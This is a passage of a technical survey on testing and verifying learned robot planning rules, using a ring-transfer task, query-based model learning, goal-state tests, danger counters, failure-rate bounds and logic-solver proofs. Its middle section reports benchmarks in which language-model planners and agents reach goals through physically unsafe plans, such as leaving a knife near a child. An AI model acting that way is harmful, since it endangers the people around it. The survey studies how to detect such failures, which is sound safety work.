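A tester who knows which rules fit the demonstrations can look for a state in which they make different predictions. In the simplified ring task, a reachable but occupied peg separates the preconditions $\{r\}$ (reachable) and $\{r,f\}$ (reachable and free). In general, a state $s$ distinguishes preconditions $p$ and $q$ if

$$p \subseteq s \quad\text{and}\quad q \not\subseteq s,$$

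or the other way round.

Such states are harder to find for a full action model, because two models may disagree only after several actions. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, use a planner to find them:

1. Their program takes two candidate models that differ in one detail, such as whether a move requires a free peg.
2. It sets up a planning problem with a separate copy of the facts for each model. An action is available if either model allows it.
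3. If both models allow an action, the program updates each copy with that model's effects. If only one allows it, the program records a disagreement.
4. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a recorded disagreement or to two different copies of the facts.
5. The robot being tested carries out this plan in a simulator. It reports how many steps it completed and what the final state was, and the program discards a model that doesn't fit the report.

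For instance, if all the pegs are free at the start, the robot has to put a ring on a peg before trying to move an arm there. Verma and colleagues prove that the planner's problem has a solution if and only if a distinguishing test exists, and that the disputed action always comes last in the plan.

The method needs surprisingly few tests given the number of possible models. An action's precondition can require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, and its effect can make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of the nine combinations are excluded because the effect would only repeat what the precondition already requires. That leaves seven options for each pair of a fact and an action, so five facts and three actions allow $7^{15}$, or about 4.7 trillion, models. The program needed 17 tests for a standard planning problem of this size, in which a robot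 carries balls between rooms. For the card game Freecell, with 100 facts and ten actions, it needed 535. The program needs so few tests because it settles one detail at a time, and ruling out an option eliminates every model that contains it.

Verma and colleagues also prove that the program always ends with models that behave exactly like the robot's own. They assume that the robot's model consists of plain lists of conditions and effects in the given vocabulary. In their experiments, a method that learned from random recordings sometimes got close to the correct model faster, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, so it was hard to know when to stop.

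This guarantee is about the robot's own model, including any mistakes in it. The method is meant to show people how an unfamiliar robot works. If the ring robot answered by consulting its learned rules, the program would reproduce a model without "free". Checking the rules themselves requires answers from an independent simulator or a teacher. But Verma and colleagues warn that their method is vulnerable to errors in the simulator's design.

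A successor, QACE, handles actions with uncertain outcomes. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives the example of a café robot that picks up an item 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time, and does nothing the other 10% of the time. One failed prediction doesn't refute a model of this robot, so QACE repeats each test, five times in the experiments. Five attempts would still miss an outcome with a 10% chance 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), although QACE also combines results from different tests.

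The QACE paper measured accuracy by comparing predictions with 3,500 random transitions. QACE reached the accuracy at which a version of GLIB that explores by setting itself goals levelled off, and needed at most 4% as many samples to get there. The paper suggests using a simulator where safety is critical, but leaves open when it is safe to run such tests on a real robot.

Deliberate tests can also separate facts that always occur together in demonstrations. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) argues that models learned from such tests are causal because the tests intervene in the situation.

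### Rare errors and long plans

Random tests can easily miss an error that a planner will run into. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had language models write the rules of games as programs. For one board game, he left a tie-break rule out of the game's description. The resulting program predicted every sampled transition correctly and was right on at least 98% of the states its planner visited. But a planner using a hand-built program with the same gap scored only 40% against a planner with the true rules, while an equal opponent scored about 50%. The tie-break decided 2.5% of random games and about half of the games between competent players.

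If a fraction $\rho$ of random runs triggers a missing rule, the chance that $N$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-\rho)^N$$

For the tie-break rule, the chance of missing the problem is 60% with 20 runs and 8% with 100. If one random run in a hundred included a move to an occupied peg, the chance of missing the problem would be 37% with 100 runs, and 299 runs would be needed to bring it below 5%.

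Aguilar Martín shows that one well-chosen test run can expose errors that random runs miss. He built a small game with hidden information and a program that drew the wrong conclusions about it. The program passed 2,000 random games without a mismatch, then lost every game it played. When he replaced one of the random games with a game by a trusted planner, four of 8,190 checks failed. A tester who requires perfect agreement would reject the program, but one who looks only at the average accuracy, still 99.95%, might accept it.

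For the ring task, testers could check the transitions in plans the robot would use and in plans a correct planner would make. The second check requires somebody to already have correct rules for the planner. Having an expert do the task in scenes with occupied pegs might be more practical.

Small errors also build up over a long plan. If each prediction is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ are correct is $p^n$. An accuracy of 99% per step gives

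$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

for 20 steps, and 66% for the 42 actions of the live teaching. Getting 20 steps right 99% of the time takes an accuracy of about 99.95% per step.

The calculation can be far too optimistic, because the program that lost every game averaged that accuracy over its checks. Errors in rules aren't independent, because a faulty rule fails whenever the case it gets wrong comes up. A rule without "free" may be right for hundreds of moves and then wrong for every move to an occupied peg. The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because a robot can check the scene again after each action and correct its facts before a false prediction affects the next step. But checking again won't prevent a collision if the rule still allows the next move.

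### How researchers evaluate recent systems

Robotics researchers often report how many tasks a robot completes instead of how well its model predicts each action. Li and colleagues report that their system, IVNTR, solved an average of 77% of unseen tasks in six simulated domains, after 500 or 2,000 demonstrations per domain. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, it succeeded in 78% of attempts at one kind of task and 55% at another. Planners that an expert built by hand did slightly better, at 83% and 59%.

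IVNTR uses prediction errors while it learns. It proposes which actions make a predicate true or false, then trains a network to recognise the predicate in the states before and after each action. Suppose it proposes that looking at an object and grasping it both make the same predicate true. If a robot looks and then grasps, the predicate would have to be true after the look and false before the grasp, but these are the same state. The network can't fit both labels, so its error on held-out demonstrations is high and IVNTR rejects the proposal. This tests the effects of actions but not their preconditions. IVNTR infers those from what the states before successful actions have in common, and it has no failed attempts to compare them with.

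*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs as few as five demonstrations of skills. A person matches pictures of the states before and after each skill, which produces a graph of states and actions. A solver then looks for the simplest action model that generates exactly that graph. By design, the learned model predicts every transition in its training data correctly, so only new transitions can test it.

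Lorang and colleagues assume that the graph is complete and free of errors. Any move missing from the graph therefore counts as impossible, whether it is a move to an occupied peg or a harmless move that nobody tried. How well the rules fit the graph cannot show whether the assumption is true.

*ExoPredicator* (2025) selects predicates partly by whether they lead to plans that resemble successful demonstrations. This favours predicates that are useful for planning, but resemblance to demonstrations is weak evidence about moves that demonstrators avoid. *One Life to Learn* (2025) evaluates predictions more directly, by measuring how well a model ranks possible next states and how closely its predictions match the real state. It reports planning results separately, which makes it easier to tell whether a failed plan came from a bad model or a bad search.

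*VisualPredicator* (2024) describes a system that learns without demonstrations, by trying actions in simulation and recording which ones fail. The system favors simple, permissive preconditions so that the robot will try unfamiliar actions. A version without this preference sometimes learned needless restrictions, such as requiring a jug to be in the coffee machine before the robot could pour from it. Permissive rules are a sensible starting point in a simulator, where a failed action does little harm and provides a negative example, but the same preference would be dangerous on a surgical robot.

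The main results are again the share of tasks solved and the amount of planning needed, but one set of tasks also tests for permissive errors. In these tasks, the robot has to cover marked areas with blocks, some of which are too heavy to lift. When a task is impossible, the system gets credit only if it finds no plan. A similar test for the ring robot would fix a blue ring to the red peg so that neither arm could remove it, then ask for a plan to put the red ring on that peg. The planner would find no plan with the correct rules, but with the rule that lacks "free", it could send the red ring to the occupied peg.

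## What does it show when the robot reaches the goal in a test?

Testers count completed tasks for learned rules by running goal-state tests. In each test, a planner uses the rules to make a plan, a robot or simulator carries it out, and the tester checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. Borys and Stepanova also checked the rules themselves and found that a robot can reach the goal even when its rules are wrong.

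### Right towers from wrong rules

The simulated robot stacks blocks into towers on a three-by-three grid. The blocks differ in material, colour and shape, but only the material matters. Stone goes on the first level, brick on the second, glass on the third and wood on the fourth. One tower must stand in the centre of the grid, and the others on permitted squares directly beside it.

Popper learned three concepts in order. The first was which material belongs on which level. This rule was added to the background knowledge, and Popper used it to learn the second concept, what counts as a tower. A tower is either a single block that suits its level, or such a block with a tower on top that starts one level higher. Because this definition refers to itself, it covers towers of any height, as long as the first rule gives the material for each level. The third concept was where towers may stand.

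The test tasks were harder than the training tasks. The training towers had two or three blocks, while the test also required a tower of four. The test used new blocks, closed the squares where towers had stood in training, and opened others. No demonstration showed where wood belongs, so Borys and Stepanova added that rule by hand.

The researchers recorded two results for each set of learned rules. Goal satisfaction means that the plan achieved the goal, and rule match means that the rules were logically correct when compared with a reference set they had written. Goal satisfaction was sometimes higher than rule match, so the planner had built acceptable towers with rules that were only approximately right.

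A robot can reach the goal in a test even if its learned rules are wrong. The planner tries sequences of blocks and returns the first plan that reaches the goal. Suppose the rules wrongly allow glass as well as brick on the second level. The tower comes out right if the planner happens to try brick first, but the planner may choose glass if someone lists the blocks in a different order. Borys and Stepanova point out that another planner could replace theirs, but rules that pass with one planner may fail with another.

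To reach 100% on both measures, the system needed an average of 40 examples for the levels, 166 for the towers and 37 for the sites, or 243 in total. When Borys and Stepanova picked the examples by hand, 13, 50 and 14 were enough, or 77 in total. These figures count the labelled positive and negative examples that Popper received, which Borys and Stepanova call demonstrations. A single run in which the robot builds a tower can supply examples for all three concepts, so there could be far fewer runs than examples.

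These examples were also easier to learn from than recordings of people would be. The program that generated them already had the correct rules, so the labels contained no mistakes. It made negative examples by swapping blocks or putting towers in the wrong place, which competent demonstrators wouldn't do. Choosing the best 77 examples requires someone who knows which distinctions matter.

Rule match is a stricter test than goal satisfaction, but it requires a correct set of rules to compare with. A team that had correct rules for surgery would give them to the robot directly. Rule match is therefore most useful in research, where it can show how often bad rules pass a goal-state test.

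Where reference rules exist, a program can compare what they allow with what the learned rules allow, instead of comparing how the two sets are written. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) describes a tool that formally checks whether two planning models can solve the same problems for any set of objects. It handled every domain examined in the paper in less than 43 seconds. A version of the ring rules with "free" and a version without it should fail this check, because only the version without it can "solve" a task whose target peg is permanently occupied.

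### What a pass leaves untested

Suppose the ring robot has the rule without "free", and the goal is to put the red ring on the red peg. If the peg is empty at the start, the robot grasps the ring, carries it to the peg and lets go. The correct rule produces the same plan, so success in this test isn't evidence for one rule over the other. If the ring and peg are on the same side of the board, the test also doesn't use the rules for passing a ring between the arms.

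Suppose a blue ring is on the red peg. The arm carries the red ring there anyway, knocks the blue ring onto the board and releases the red one. The red ring is now on the red peg, so the robot passes the test. Requiring every ring to be on the correct peg may not help, because the robot can then pick up the blue ring and take it to the blue peg, leaving a final state that doesn't show the collision. If a learner treated this run as a success, the mistake would do the same damage as a teacher's mistaken approval.

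One error can also hide another. The rule that Meli and Fiorini's system learned for moving to a peg lacks the condition "free", and it also forbids grey pegs. In a scene where the only safe solution is to park a ring temporarily on a grey peg, the planner would find no plan if the ban on grey pegs were the only error, and the tester would notice. Because the rule also lacks "free", the planner has no reason to park the ring and sends it straight to an occupied peg. If the run happens to end well, the robot passes the test despite both errors.

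Goal-state tests are better at exposing other faults. If a rule is so restrictive that no plan exists, the robot fails. It should also fail if the false effect about placing rings makes it stop with the ring still in the gripper, though that depends on how the tester defines the goal. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that washes a cup with every motion succeeding, yet the cup may be dirty, so the tester needs a separate way to observe cleanliness. For the ring robot, the goal should require an open gripper as well as a ring around the peg.

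### Scoring danger separately

Cui, Zhao and colleagues write in *EmbodiSafety* (2026) that task success largely defines progress in AI models for robots, while too little attention goes to whether the models' decisions are physically safe. But planning researchers have long had tools that examine more than the final state. One is VAL, a program that checks a plan against a reference model. It first tests whether each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches it, then compares the final state with the goal (*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, 2024).

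VAL would reject a plan at the step where the arm moves to an occupied peg if it used handwritten ring rules as the reference, but it would accept the same plan if it used the learned rules. Handwritten rules can have gaps too. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013), which also uses VAL, warns that a specification may omit constraints that people take for granted.

VAL's verdict doesn't distinguish an action that is impossible from one that is possible but harmful. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, keep the two apart by adding a danger counter, $d$, to the planning model. Some actions have a danger condition $c_a$ and an amount $\delta_a$. After step $i$, the counter is

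$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta_{a_i} & \text{if } c_{a_i} \text{ was true before the action} \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and the counter $d$ ends no higher than a set limit, which is zero in the benchmark. In the ring task, a move to a peg could add 1 if the peg already holds a ring. A plan that knocks the blue ring off and later puts it in the right place would then reach the goal with $d = 1$, and count as workable but unsafe. The method also allows negative amounts for actions that reduce a danger, such as cleaning up a spill. A surgical team shouldn't use negative amounts to cancel out a collision that has already happened.

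Zhang and colleagues used the counter to test 23 large language models as planners. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. Putting it on the table or in a drawer achieves the goal, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child. The models were given the child's location but not the danger conditions.

The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Five models reached the goal in more than 90% of tasks. Of the plans that reached it, between 48% and 81% were also safe, depending on the model. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be safer. They also wrote plans directly instead of learning rules from demonstrations. Still, scoring them only on whether they reached the goal would have given all five high marks and hidden most of the difference between them.

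Other agents also complete tasks unsafely. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on websites, phones and simulated robots, and reported success and safety together. The worst result was an agent that completed the task but did something unsafe in 41% of cases. Even the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks safely.

The safe plan in Zhang and colleagues' tasks typically takes one more action than the dangerous one, and models tended to do worse on safety when the safe plan took more extra actions. The ring robot's planner has a worse version of this problem, because clearing a peg takes several extra actions.

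A danger counter only counts dangers that somebody has described, but the descriptions can come from sources other than demonstrations or memory. Zhang and colleagues drew some of their dangers from hospital injury records and a database of social norms. A language model turned this material into planning tasks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks. A surgical training centre could similarly look for missing conditions in its records of collisions and dropped rings, which contain the failures that good demonstrations leave out.

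Dangers also differ in severity, which *CAPSafe* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for ignoring. A team using a danger counter could give a damaged blood vessel more weight than a dropped ring. It would still need to report the two separately, because fewer minor mishaps could offset a serious injury in a single total.

### How many passes are enough?

If the robot passes every test, its true failure rate may still be well above zero. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for missing a rare error. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

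$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

For larger $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note in a medical journal, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to every practising surgeon. The same reasoning applies to a new operation that has had no complications so far.

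Robotics teams often run too few tests to establish a 1% bound on the failure rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one prominent team runs each task 50 times on hardware and 200 times in simulation for each condition. If none of those runs failed, the bounds would be 5.8% and 1.5%.

By this standard, the evidence for learned rules is weak. Meli and colleagues tested their 2020 rules in a single scene, which gives a bound of 95%. Borys and Stepanova carried out 40 evaluations, which would give a bound of 7% if all were independent and successful. But they used only ten random divisions of the blocks, with four sets of training data sharing one test task in each. Ten independent passes would give a bound of 26%. Even that is too favourable, because the researchers singled out the rules learned from 243 examples after the test results reached 100% at that number. The formula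 doesn't allow for this kind of selection.

### When the calculation doesn't apply

The bound applies only to what the tester counts as a failure. If the ring robot passes 299 tests that check only the goal state, the tester has evidence that it rarely misses the goal, but no bound on how often it causes a collision. To bound the collision rate, the tester would have to check each run for collisions.

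The tests must also be independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses a more general version of the bound that allows for failures, draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for every run. Running the ring robot 59 times from the same scene could reveal an unreliable gripper, but it would mostly repeat the same plan, so as a test of the rules it is closer to one test than to 59. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes a similar point about robots that handle unfamiliar objects, where the number of different objects matters more than the number of attempts.

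Different scenes can still be related, for instance if one person designs them all and never thinks of an occupied peg. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers an assessor who isn't sure that tests are independent. At first, the doubt makes little difference. As passes accumulate, however, confidence calculated by assuming independence approaches certainty, while a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall. It can fall because a very long series of passes is also what one would expect if the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

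Selecting tests by their results causes a different problem. A tester who restarts the count after each failure will eventually get 59 passes in a row, even from a poor robot. Similarly, if an engineer corrects a rule after a failure and reruns the old scenes, passes show that the correction works in those scenes, but the engineer needs new scenes to estimate the failure rate.

Finally, the test scenes need to resemble those the robot will meet. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test set with nine cats for every dog gives an accuracy of 94%, and one with nine dogs for every cat gives 86%. With the actual proportions in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. The testers can correct their results by weighting them:

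$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of situations of type $k$ in real use, and $p_k$ is the failure rate for that type.

Suppose the ring robot's rule fails exactly when the target peg is occupied. If the peg is occupied in 1% of the possible test scenes, there is a 55% chance that the robot will pass a test of 59 random scenes without a failure. If the peg is occupied in 20% of scenes in real use, the robot will fail one run in five. Weighting can correct for a test with too few occupied pegs, but not for a test with none, because the tester would have no failure rate for occupied pegs to put into the formula.

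By this formula, testing a rare kind of scene separately can also take fewer tests. Suppose occupied target pegs make up 2% of real use. If the robot passes 59 independent tests in such scenes, the upper bound on its failure rate in them is 5%, so they add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Getting the overall bound that low with random scenes would take 2,995 passes. The other 98% of situations would still need their own tests.

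*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) applies a related idea to software. Its tool uses logic to work out the outcome for whole groups of inputs at once and runs random tests only on the rest. When failures were rare and concentrated in certain groups, it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than ordinary random testing. The method requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs, which may be hard to find out for a robot that nobody has used yet.

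Ray and Thakkar also point out that finding a failure doesn't show how often failures happen. For learned rules, though, a specific failure may be more useful to know about than the failure rate. One move to an occupied peg is enough to show that the ring rule lacks a condition, which a person can then add. So it makes sense to look for failures in deliberately difficult scenes first, and to estimate the failure rate with random scenes once the rules are final.

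### Building a harder test set

Small tests make it easier to see which rule is wrong. *Planning from video game descriptions* (2021) borrows unit tests from software engineering. For each part of a planning model, its method sets up the smallest problem that uses that part and checks at every step that the game is in the expected state. A small test for the ring rule needs only one arm, a ring in its gripper and a peg with another ring on it. The arm shouldn't move to that peg.

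The test set should also contain tasks the robot has to refuse, such as delivering a ring to a peg that has another ring fixed to it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, distinguish between commands that are harmful in themselves and ordinary commands that are dangerous in a particular situation. A household robot should refuse to cut a television cable, but if asked to toast a sandwich in a flammable wrapper, it should remove the wrapper and then toast the sandwich. Likewise, the ring robot should clear the target peg if the ring on it is loose. The test set needs tasks the robot should carry out safely as well as tasks it should refuse, because a robot that refused everything would pass every test that calls for refusal.

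To score a refusal, the tester has to know whether the goal can be reached safely. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) checks this with a separate search, which tries sequences of actions in a simulator while avoiding a given set of bad states. If the search finds a solution, the robot was wrong to give up. If it finds none, the task may be impossible, or the search may have stopped too early.

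Some research on testing policies, which are programs that choose an action in each state, uses the same principle. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022) count a state as a bug only if another policy would do better from there. They also argue that a test can have a different aim from training. For example, a self-driving car may have learned to save time as well as avoid accidents, but testers can check for accidents alone.

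Checking every step matters most for the missing condition. The IS-Bench benchmark, as *EMBGuard* (2026) describes it, has some safety conditions that must hold before particular actions and others that must hold only at the end. In the ring task, "the target peg is free" belongs in the first group and "no ring is left on the board" in the second. Son and colleagues also classify what went wrong in an unsafe plan, which gives an engineer more information than recording only that it failed. If the ring robot never clears the peg, a step is missing. If it clears the peg only after bringing the new ring, the steps are in the wrong order.

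A program can look for such failures by itself. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, ignore the goal, except as a point where a run may end, and search for runs that reach an unsafe state. Their method works as follows:

1. A person states what counts as unsafe.
2. The program runs the policy in a model where actions can have several outcomes. It favours outcomes that bring the run closer to an unsafe state.
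3. When it finds an unsafe run, it checks whether a different policy could have guaranteed safety from the states along the way.
4. It looks for the decision that took the run from a state where safety was still guaranteed to one where it wasn't.

In most domains where chance played a part, this found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random. The most effective version of the final step identified at least one faulty decision in 86% of the unsafe runs, and there was usually only one. Jain and colleagues tested neural networks, but a planner with learned rules also chooses actions, so the approach should work for it too. For example, if an arm could drop a ring in several places, the program would favour the outcome where the ring lands on a peg that another ring needs.

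No single way of generating tests is likely to find every failure. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found little overlap between the failures that different methods uncovered, and recommends combining the methods. It considers random testing reasonable for simple tasks, but random tests missed rare dangerous situations in complex simulations.

Automatic comparisons can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) finds bugs by comparing a policy with other versions from its own training. If another version has a better plan for some state, that state counts as a bug. This works if the comparison uses a correct model of the task, in which forbidden shortcuts fail. If a team compared versions of the ring rules only by plan length, the version without "free" would rank higher whenever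 the target peg was occupied, and the correct version would appear to have the bug.

These searches still need a description of harm, but it can be more general than the missing condition. A person who never thinks of occupied pegs may still know that rings shouldn't collide. If a simulator detects collisions independently of the learned rules, a program can start from that requirement and discover the problem with occupied pegs. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) describes a systematic way to search for a plan that reaches the goal but breaks a safety requirement. Each search covers one planning problem, so finding no such plan for one arrangement of rings doesn't show that another arrangement is safe.

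## What can be proved about learned rules?

A proof can cover every scene that the rules can describe, including those with occupied pegs that no demonstrator approached, while a test covers only the scenes that a person or a program has set up. Learned logic rules are suited to proof because a solver can use them directly. Someone still has to write down what the rules should guarantee, in the same vocabulary as the rules.

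### Searching for a contradiction

The usual method assumes that the rules break the requirement and looks for a contradiction:

1. A person states the requirement. "No arm may move to an occupied peg" becomes $\mathrm{move}(a,p) \rightarrow \mathrm{free}(p)$ for every arm $a$ and peg $p$.
2. A program negates it. There is now some arm $a$ that may move to some peg $p$, and $p$ is not free.
3. The program adds this statement to the learned rules.
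4. A solver looks for a contradiction. If it derives one, no situation can break the requirement. If the statements are consistent, they describe a situation that does, which is a counterexample.

The correct precondition $\{r,f\}$ (reachable and free) passes. It allows an arm to move to a peg if and only if the arm can reach the peg and the peg is free. The permitted move in step 2 therefore implies that the peg is free, which contradicts the other half of step 2. The precondition $\{r\}$ fails because the permitted move then implies only that the arm can reach the peg, which contradicts nothing in step 2. Any reachable peg with a ring on it is a counterexample.

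A rule written with `:-` gives a condition under which an arm may move, but in ordinary logic it doesn't exclude other conditions that would also permit the move. A program has to turn this "if" into "if and only if" before a theorem prover can use the rule. *Discovering and Proving Invariants in Answer Set Programming and Planning* (Lühne, 2019) describes a tool called anthem that makes this translation automatically. Lühne combined anthem with a theorem prover to show that two logic programs are interchangeable, and planned to check requirements in a similar way.

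### Asking for a plan that breaks the requirement

A counterexample about a single moment may describe a scene that never arises. An answer set solver can search for a whole plan instead, because each answer set of a planning program is one possible course of events. In Meli and Fiorini's handwritten program, the rule for moving to a peg requires only that the arm can reach it, and a separate constraint forbids moves to occupied pegs. Deleting the constraint leaves the precondition $\{r\}$. Two new lines then ask for a violation:

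```
violation :- move(Arm, peg, Peg, T), placed(ring, Ring, peg, Peg, T).
:- not violation.
```

The first line defines a violation as a move, at some step `T`, to a peg that has a ring on it. The second line has nothing before the `:-`, so it is a constraint. It discards every course of events without a violation, so any plan the solver returns is a counterexample.

Suppose the blue ring is on the red peg, the red ring lies loose on the board, and the left arm can reach both rings and the peg. The solver can return a one-action plan in which the left arm moves to the red peg with an empty gripper. This plan breaks the requirement, but a planner would be unlikely to propose it because it delivers no ring.

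In *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties*, Shrinah and Eder call a plan an invalid counterexample if it violates a safety property but no planner would produce it for the given goal. Their example is a planning model for cave divers, who must never be deep in the cave without a full oxygen tank at hand. When Shrinah and Eder searched for any violation, their tools returned a plan in which a diver takes one tank, swims in and has no oxygen left to get back. No planner would produce this plan if the goal were to photograph the cave and return to the surface. When they also required the plan to reach that goal, the tools found no violation.

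To set up this search, they ask a solver to refute the statement

$$\neg(F\,\neg p \,\wedge\, F\,g)$$

where $F$ means "eventually", $p$ is the safety requirement and $g$ is the goal. The solver can refute it only with a plan that breaks the requirement and reaches the goal. The search also stops at the goal, since a violation after the task is finished isn't part of the plan.

If the goal is to have the red ring on the red peg, the solver finds this plan under $\{r\}$:

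| Step | Action of the left arm | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves to the red ring | the arm is at the red ring |
| 2 | grasps | the arm holds the red ring |
| 3 | moves to the red peg | the arm is at the red peg, which still holds the blue ring |
| 4 | releases | both rings are on the red peg |

A plan that first parks the blue ring on a grey peg takes nine steps, five more than the one with the collision.

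The one-step plan is still useful because it shows which rule is faulty. If a team included the goal in the search, it would also have to repeat the search for every other goal and starting scene.

A search can also find no violation simply because no plan reaches the goal. The handwritten rules printed in Meli and Fiorini's paper have this problem if their effects are taken literally. An arm that moves to a peg stops being "at" its ring, even with the ring in its gripper, but placing a ring requires the arm to be at the ring and the peg at the same time. No arm could deliver a ring to a new peg, and someone could mistake the empty search result for a proof of safety. (The four-step plan above assumes that a held ring travels with the arm.) Shrinah and Eder avoid this mistake by first checking that some plan reaches the goal.

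### What "no plan found" means

An answer set solver searches for plans of a fixed length $n$. The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives the underlying theorem that a plan of $n$ steps reaches the goal if and only if the program for length $n$ has a matching answer set. If the solver finds no violation within ten steps, the rules may still permit one that takes eleven.

The requirement "no arm may move to an occupied peg" concerns one move at a time, and the contradiction above used only the precondition. The proof therefore covers every move in every plan, however long.

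A requirement about the state of the board takes more work to prove. To prove that no peg ever holds two rings, a solver can use induction, showing that this is true at the start and that no action can make it false. Suppose both arms start away from the pegs. Only a release can put a ring on a peg, so a second ring could get there only if an arm holding a ring were at an occupied peg. Under $\{r,f\}$, the peg was free when the arm moved there, but the other arm might have filled it since. The proof therefore fails, and the solver can construct a plan in which both arms take rings to the same free peg. This failure shows that the rules depend on the assumption that only one arm can reach each peg, which follows from how Meli and Fiorini define reachability. The proof succeeds once that assumption is added.

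Finding such helpful facts is often the hard part of a proof by induction. Lühne's system ginkgo looks for them automatically. While working on one planning problem, a solver learns constraints that rule out combinations of facts leading to dead ends. Ginkgo generalises these constraints to all time steps and tries to prove that each one always holds.

### Are logic rules easier to verify than neural networks?

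*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) examines whether ILP is safer than deep learning. It recommends the contradiction method for requirements written in Datalog, a restricted logic language whose rules cannot build new objects out of old ones, so a program about a fixed set of arms and pegs has only finitely many facts to consider. The method also works for some richer requirements, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like $2^{2^n}$ for a problem of size $n$.

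Logic programs have no advantage over neural networks in the worst case. Leech and colleagues point out that verification is NP-hard for both, which means that no known method is fast on every large instance. In practice, they think the output of an ILP system is often easy to verify. In 2020, methods that give a definite answer could handle neural networks with thousands of nodes, and less thorough methods could handle about 100,000. The rules for peg transfer have a few dozen conditions, so their small size accounts for much of their advantage.

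*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a robot in which a large model interprets the scene but a small neural network chooses the action. The small network receives a few sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, and a summary from the large model. The small network's safety proof has to hold for every possible summary, so a mistake by the large model can't cause an action that the proof excludes. The safety requirement also refers directly to sensor readings, whereas a proof about ring rules assumes that the software has correctly identified which pegs are free. However, "the peg already has a ring on it" is much harder to express as a range of distances than as a predicate.

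Leech and colleagues also argue that people can repair logic rules more easily, by adding or removing clauses. The smallest edit is to add the requirement itself, provided that the result is still consistent. In the ring task, the rule "an arm may move to any reachable peg" and the requirement "an arm may move only to free pegs" contradict each other in ordinary logic as soon as a reachable peg has a ring on it. An answer set planner avoids the contradiction because its rules list moves the solver can choose, and a constraint removes some of them. One added line therefore repairs Meli and Fiorini's kind of program. In a plain logic program, somebody has to replace the rule with a narrower one, since an extra clause could only permit more moves.

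Relearning the rules can undo a repair. Leech and colleagues note that reversing the label of one example can completely change the output of an inductive logic programming (ILP) system. Meli and Fiorini's system relearns rules after every rejection in live teaching, so a team would need a new proof each time, though a solver could probably run such a small proof automatically.

### Building the requirement into the learner

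A team can also prevent the learner from returning rules that break the requirement. Leech and colleagues suggest adding the requirement to the background knowledge, so that the learner has to find rules consistent with it. They note that some probabilistic systems can still return rules that contradict the background knowledge, and that a learner that tolerates noise may be influenced by a requirement given as examples without strictly enforcing it. ILASP, for instance, may return a shorter rule that violates an example, but not one that violates a constraint in the background knowledge.

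A constraint in the background knowledge that forbids moves to occupied pegs can make the missing condition, "free", less likely to appear in the rule. Adding it would make the rule longer without excluding any further move, so a learner that prefers short rules would keep $\{r\}$. The program as a whole is safe, but the error would return if someone copied the rule into another program without the constraint.

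Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, prove a guarantee of this kind for a different type of model. Their system learns an automaton, a network of states and arrows that accepts sequences of events that complete a task. Probabilities on the arrows record which routes the demonstrators preferred. The system starts with a tree that contains exactly the demonstrated sequences, then merges similar states. Merging lets the automaton accept new sequences, but too much merging loses some of the task's conditions.

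One test used five demonstrations of a robot in a grid world. The robot had to reach a charging station without touching lava, and if it went through water, it had to dry off on a carpet before charging. When set to merge cautiously, the system learned that the robot must visit the carpet after water. When set to merge aggressively, it learned only that the robot must reach a charging station. Like the missing "free", this error is permissive and came from a preference for small models. Watanabe and colleagues describe the choice of setting as an open problem.

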